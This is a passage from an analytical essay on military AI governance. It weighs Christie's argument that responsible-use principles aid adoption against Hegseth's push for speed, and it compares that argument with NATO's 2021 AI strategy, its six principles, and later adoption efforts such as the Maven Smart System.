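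Hegseth and Christie disagree about only some of the rules that slow adoption. Hegseth complains, for instance, that software approved in one part of the department needs fresh approval in another. Christie never defended that, and removing the second approval does not reduce safety if the first was sound. They do conflict over testing, where the calculation above supports Hegseth's position on office software and Christie's on vehicles and weapons. Hegseth mostly does not distinguish between these two categories. He orders measures of speed, use and effect on missions, but not of failures, so his department could miss evidence that it had gone too fast.

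### Are voluntary principles too vague?

Other critics think that such principles do too little. In *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Richard Moyes went through the UN list line by line for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons. He found that most of the list repeated existing duties or things nobody disputed. No state in the talks had claimed that humanitarian law did not apply, so affirming it "adds nothing". He considered the principle on people and machines useful only as a placeholder. Its phrase "operational context" could mean one particular attack or merely that a weapon will be used at sea.

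Moyes's most serious point is that an army could authorise a weapon to act so widely that its commander is formally accountable for results he could not reasonably have controlled. The principles require accountability but do not limit how much freedom a weapon may have. Moyes also saw a political danger that agreement on general words could take the place of agreement on rules. France and Germany had presented the same 11 principles as a "political declaration", which allowed them to say that they had delivered what they promised.

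One reply is that the principles were never meant to be final. Moyes himself points out that their text describes them as guidance for further work, and Christie offers them only as a baseline. Moyes also found that one principle, on risk assessment in design, development, testing and deployment, might open "some productive space". It is the UN principle closest to Christie's loop, and engineers can act on it.

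Later events partly support Christie's hope that principles become more precise. By December 2025, the same UN group's draft *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) contained outright prohibitions on using certain autonomous weapons. But diplomats had taken six years to write it, and it was still a draft. In March 2026, the Red Cross warned that time was short because, without a binding agreement, patterns in how states develop and use these weapons "may become difficult to reverse" (ICRC, 2026).

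States did not reach one that year. On 21 November, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an "instrument", although nearly 100 had backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The instrument's legal status remains undecided. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States.

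Being vague and being voluntary are separate faults. The American principle of governability is fairly precise, but a later secretary can neglect it without breaking any law, and Hegseth's order to realign all guidance shows how easily priorities change. A government can bind its suppliers to a voluntary principle by writing it into contracts with a numerical limit, such as a maximum stopping distance, but the government remains free to drop the clause. The critics are right about this, and Christie's loop offers no remedy, because the engineers who clarify a principle cannot make a state follow it.

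Vague rules can also slow adoption, which both sides have reason to avoid. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A team that doesn't know whether its product counts as an autonomous weapon can't tell which review it needs. Trump's memorandum orders an update of the American directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, and a clearer definition in the directive could save time and prevent mistakes.

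### Agile development against assurance

Christie's recommendations on adoption and on responsible use come closest to contradicting each other over development method. For adoption, he recommends Agile, which works from loose problem statements and gives users products "before they are mature", as his 2021 chapter puts it. The American principle of reliability requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. A team cannot show that a system is safe for its purpose while the purpose is still changing. Christie does not mention this problem in the article.

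The amount of testing required makes the problem worse. To be 95% confident that the truck's stop command fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. If they then change the software in a way that could affect stopping, they cannot assume the old results still hold. A team that updated its model every 30 days would have to run 100 trials a day to retest this one function of one vehicle.

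Several measures can reduce the conflict. Christie's chapter mentions software industry methods that build security checks into every round of development, and engineers could do the same with safety tests. Simulation, which the article recommends, makes it cheap to run many trials, provided the simulation resembles the road. Engineers could also put the stop command in a small, separate program that does not change when they update the driving model, so that most earlier test results remain valid. The army can leave the problem loosely defined in the laboratory but specify the permitted use of each version it sends to soldiers.

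The last measure slows Agile development. The delay is small and often unnecessary for a financial system whose errors a clerk can correct, but for a weapon it could turn monthly releases into yearly ones. Christie's claim therefore holds for Agile development up to release. After that, whether it holds depends on how much harm an immature version can do.

### What evidence would decide between the views

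Neither Christie nor Hegseth gives figures for how long testing takes or how many failures it prevents. The most useful measure would be the time from a project's start until soldiers use the system regularly, including projects that armies later withdraw or abandon. Researchers would have to compare similar projects, such as two supply trucks, one tested early and one not, because engineers test dangerous systems more and those systems take longer anyway.

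Hegseth's waiver board could supply such cases. If projects with waivers reached regular use sooner than similar projects without them, and failed no more often, he would have good evidence that the waived requirements were a waste of time. If soldiers stopped using the exempted systems, or the systems caused more accidents per hour of use, Christie's view would be more plausible. Officials may choose the safest projects for waivers, so they would have to publish the reasons for their choices along with failure records and test results. Some of that would be secret, but failure rates for logistics and office software need not be.

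The charge of vagueness is easier to test. An army could give the same principle to several engineering teams and ask each to write requirements for the same truck. If one team produced a stopping distance and another a training course for drivers, the principle would be too vague to guide design. The army could also publish how many projects it had changed or cancelled because of a principle. If there were none over several years, either the projects were already sound or the principles had no effect, and the failure records would help show which.

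## How the article compares with NATO's 2021 strategy and later policy

Allied defence ministers agreed NATO's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, and NATO (2021) released a summary the next day. The full text is not public, so an argument missing from the summary could still be in the strategy.

In the summary, NATO lists four aims: to set an example of responsible use, to speed up adoption while improving interoperability, to protect Allies' AI technology and ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups. The first two match the two halves of Christie's article, in reverse order. The other two have almost no counterpart in it.

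### The six principles

Allies and NATO committed to six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply throughout an AI application's life. The table compares them with the five principles the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020.

| Principle | What allies and NATO committed to | Main difference from the American text |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Obey national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, as applicable | A separate principle, where the Americans treated law as the foundation |
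| Responsibility and accountability | Use judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Adds accountability |
| Explainability and traceability | Make systems appropriately understandable and open to review | Adds explainability, but drops the words "auditable" and "documentation" |
| Reliability | Define uses explicitly and test within them throughout the life cycle | Adds NATO or national certification |
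| Governability | Detect and avoid unintended consequences, and act on unintended behaviour | Adds human-machine interaction and loosens the requirement for an off switch |
| Bias mitigation | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Also names bias in datasets |

In June 2021 Soare wrote that allies "remain divided on the ethical and legal specifics" of using new technologies in war. Four months later all 30 allies endorsed the principles, and the general wording probably made this easier. Governments that had argued at the UN over "human control" and "human judgement" could all accept "appropriate human-machine interaction", since each could decide for itself what was appropriate. But an officer in one country cannot tell from this wording what an ally's system must allow its operator to do.

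### What allies kept, added and left out

| Subject | Christie's article | Public summary of the 2021 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption and responsible use | Two pillars that support each other | The first two of four aims |
| Enterprise, mission support and operational AI | A possible guide to priorities for adoption and principles | All three named, with the same principles for each |
| International law and values | "Lawfulness" in a list of concepts | A principle of its own, and a commitment to allied values |
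| Bias | Part of quality control for data | A principle of its own |
| Explainability and traceability | Absent | A principle of its own |
| Testing | "Essential", with help from simulation | Certification and national test centres |
| Standards | NATO's existing strength, useful for interoperability | Cooperation with international AI standards bodies |
| Hostile interference and malicious use | Absent | Central to two of the four aims |
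| Talent, computing and data | Complements that all need investment | A workforce and data infrastructure, without the economic argument |
| Agile | Recommended | Absent |

Allies kept the three classes but applied every principle to all of them. This avoids a weakness in Christie's scheme, which treats an unfair personnel system as low-risk even though it conflicts with the principle of bias mitigation. Allies also promised to minimise bias based on gender, ethnicity and personal attributes. Officials lost guidance on where to be strictest, although NATO promised to assess risks or impacts before deploying AI.

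The 2021 strategy's largest addition concerns enemies. Christie wanted tests of whether a system works as intended, but an enemy will look for conditions that the tests missed. For example, if a network finds vehicles in drone footage, an enemy could paint its trucks with patterns that the network mistakes for something else. Allies therefore agreed that they should develop security certification for AI, including threat analysis and audits that "stress-test" a system. They also expected hostile states to spread disinformation to turn the public against military AI.

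The summary of NATO's 2021 strategy leaves out Christie's economic argument about complements. NATO lists a capable workforce, secure data infrastructure, cyber defences and cooperation with companies and universities as the foundations of its plans. It does not discuss whether these are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are in place, so the summary gives ministries no warning against investing in one and neglecting the rest.

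The word "agile" is missing too, although Soare had reported that the coming strategies would outline "new agile and dynamic business models for AI adoption". Her report is weak evidence about the full text because her source was Christie's article, where "Agile" and "dynamic" are the key words on adoption. She may have been repeating his recommendation rather than describing a draft.

### Whether the article anticipated the strategy

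In his 2020 NATO article, Christie links governability to "technical abilities to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate". This wording resembles NATO's later principle, but both follow the US Department of Defense's text, and NATO's version is closer to it. The Department and NATO both refer to a system's "intended functions" and to systems that "demonstrate" unintended behaviour, and Christie uses neither expression. NATO's drafters must therefore have worked from the American text or something derived from it, and not from the article alone. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended the principle in October 2019, more than a year before Christie published. Air & Space Forces Magazine also noted how similar the American and NATO principles are.

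Allies changed the American governability text in two places. They added human-machine interaction, which is the subject of the 2019 UN principle. They also replaced the required ability to disengage or deactivate a system with the ability "to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation". The imaginary supply truck needs a stop command under the American text, but a command that slows it to walking pace might be enough under NATO's. The looser wording suits aircraft better but gives engineers a less exact requirement.

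The three classes are a better sign of Christie's influence. They come from the RAND study, and the drafters did not take them from the American principles, which distinguish only combat from non-combat uses. Christie worked on the strategy and could have brought the classes into it, but someone else at NATO could also have read the study.

Christie named four of the six principles, but he was listing concepts that allied governments had already addressed in public, so the article was more of a preview than a prediction. He was right about where allies would look for agreement. According to the summary, they developed the principles from "Allied approaches and relevant work in applicable international fora", the two baselines he had proposed. He did not hint at the two aims on protection. Nothing in the texts suggests that the article itself, as distinct from his work inside NATO, changed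 what ministers agreed.

Christie and Zoe Stanley-Lockman wrote "An Artificial Intelligence Strategy for NATO", which the NATO Library lists as a *NATO Review* article of 25 October 2021, four days after defence ministers adopted the strategy. In 2022 Christie cited that article and wrote that the strategy's principles "build on emerging national commitments". He kept his two pillars, adoption and responsible state behaviour, in *NATO and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book chapter he wrote with Amy Ertan.

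### From principles to checks

Christie expected engineering work to make principles more precise. In October 2022 ministers agreed to set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which could help with this. NATO announced that the board's first task would be a certification standard for responsible AI. When the board began work on 7 February 2023, NATO (2023) expected the standard by the end of that year. The standard was to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability.

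NATO planned a process standard, which normally covers how a team works rather than how well its product performs. For the truck, such a standard might require engineers to choose a maximum stopping distance and test the truck against it, without specifying the distance. NATO's own bodies must comply once the standard exists, and their project owners must periodically assess how well they follow the principles. All of this is voluntary for national governments. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". Christie had claimed that rules can help adoption, and NATO made this a condition for the board's rules.

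NATO does not appear to have issued the standard. The timeline on NATO's web page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of work but not its completion. A toolkit does exist. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said that his team and NATO had adapted the team's interactive checklist to NATO's principles, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. The NATO version was not public, so outsiders could not judge whether it gave engineers exact requirements.

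Johnson also gave a reason for shared rules that Christie had not. If two allies check AI in compatible ways, one may be able to accept the other's certificate and skip its own checks, which could save a lot of time in an alliance of 32 countries. This works only while the methods stay compatible, and Hegseth's order to realign American guidance could make them diverge.

The UN's 2019 principles on lethal autonomous weapons, the other baseline in Christie's article, entered NATO policy through the Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022. In the plan, NATO applies its own six principles to autonomous systems that use AI and promises to align with the UN principles. NATO treats its principles as complementary to any guidelines still "to be agreed" in the UN talks, which leaves room for stricter UN guidelines.

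Britain's experience shows how much work remains after a government chooses its principles. The UK Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022 and detailed instructions in 2024. Seventeen defence organisations have since nominated senior officers for responsible AI, who submit annual statements with auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still described the effort as "at a formative stage". It also reported that the instructions had given teams more confidence to proceed and helped companies understand what the ministry wanted. Both effects support Christie's claim, but the ministry was judging its own policy and gave no figures for time saved.

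### Adoption since 2024

Allies revised the strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI. NATO kept the four aims almost unchanged and restated the six principles, but it called it "vital" to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It also set nine desired outcomes:

- more uses of AI in NATO's own organisation, in keeping with the principles
- measurable steps to bring AI into allied forces through NATO's defence planning
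- a workforce ready for AI
- standards, review processes and other tools for responsible adoption
- a better understanding of AI, including its use by rivals
- the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluation
- growing interoperability between AI systems
- more influence on international norms for responsible use
- measures for combining AI with other new technologies

Four of the nine refer to responsible use or to the principles, so allies had not abandoned the responsible-use half of the policy. But NATO's defence planning process sets targets for each ally and reviews its progress, so an ally can face measurable commitments to adopt AI while remaining free to ignore the tools for using it responsibly.

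Christie's three ingredients reappear in the revision. Allies call good data a "prerequisite", discuss retraining and expert staff, and list the energy demands of AI computing as a concern. They also worry that the world may run short of good public data for training models. Christie had stressed that the supply of data grows with output. That may be true of an air force's maintenance records, but it is less reassuring for a company that has already trained its models on much of the public internet.

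In June 2025 allied leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which allows at most 24 months to bring new technological products into their armed forces. The plan is meant to help governments "accept risk", but it also provides for NATO approval standards to build trust in new products. In March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia held its first testing and evaluation campaign for uncrewed systems. NATO is using these tests to speed up purchases, much as Christie hoped.

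NATO bought the Maven Smart System far more quickly than the plan requires. Its communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Janes (2025) reported that allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition and that nine NATO nations were already using Maven. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026). It supports models from the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta, and its developers added more than 50 applications during 2025. Adding functions to a system already in service resembles the Agile method that Christie recommended, although NATO started from a commercial product.

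Less is known about responsible use of Maven. NCIA lists targeting among the system's functions, so a mistake could contribute to an attack on the wrong people. The agency promises that commanders will be able to use AI "safely and securely", but it did not mention the six principles or the review board in its announcement. Rozouvan reports that the system has full security accreditation for classified networks, but this does not show how often its suggestions are right. NATO could answer some of these doubts by publishing a summary of any self-assessment that Maven's project owners have made. NATO specified and bought Maven in six months, but it has not recorded finishing the certification standard almost four years after starting work on it.

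At their summit in Ankara on 8 July 2026, NATO leaders declared that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They did not mention responsible use. The omission means little by itself, because the declaration is only six paragraphs long and covers AI models in half a sentence, but it fits a broader change of emphasis. The NATO web page of November 2026 lists faster adoption first among the four aims and responsible use second, the reverse of the order in 2021 and 2024.

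The six principles still stand, and the same page lists them all and describes the review board as the focal point of NATO's work on responsible AI. Agreement among allies is less secure. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) says European governments had assumed that American policy would stay within the principles, and that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. It concludes that Washington has "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". That underrates the testing and controllability that Trump's June memorandum still requires, but European ministries can no longer assume compliance. They will have to write the principles into their contracts and check the weapons themselves.
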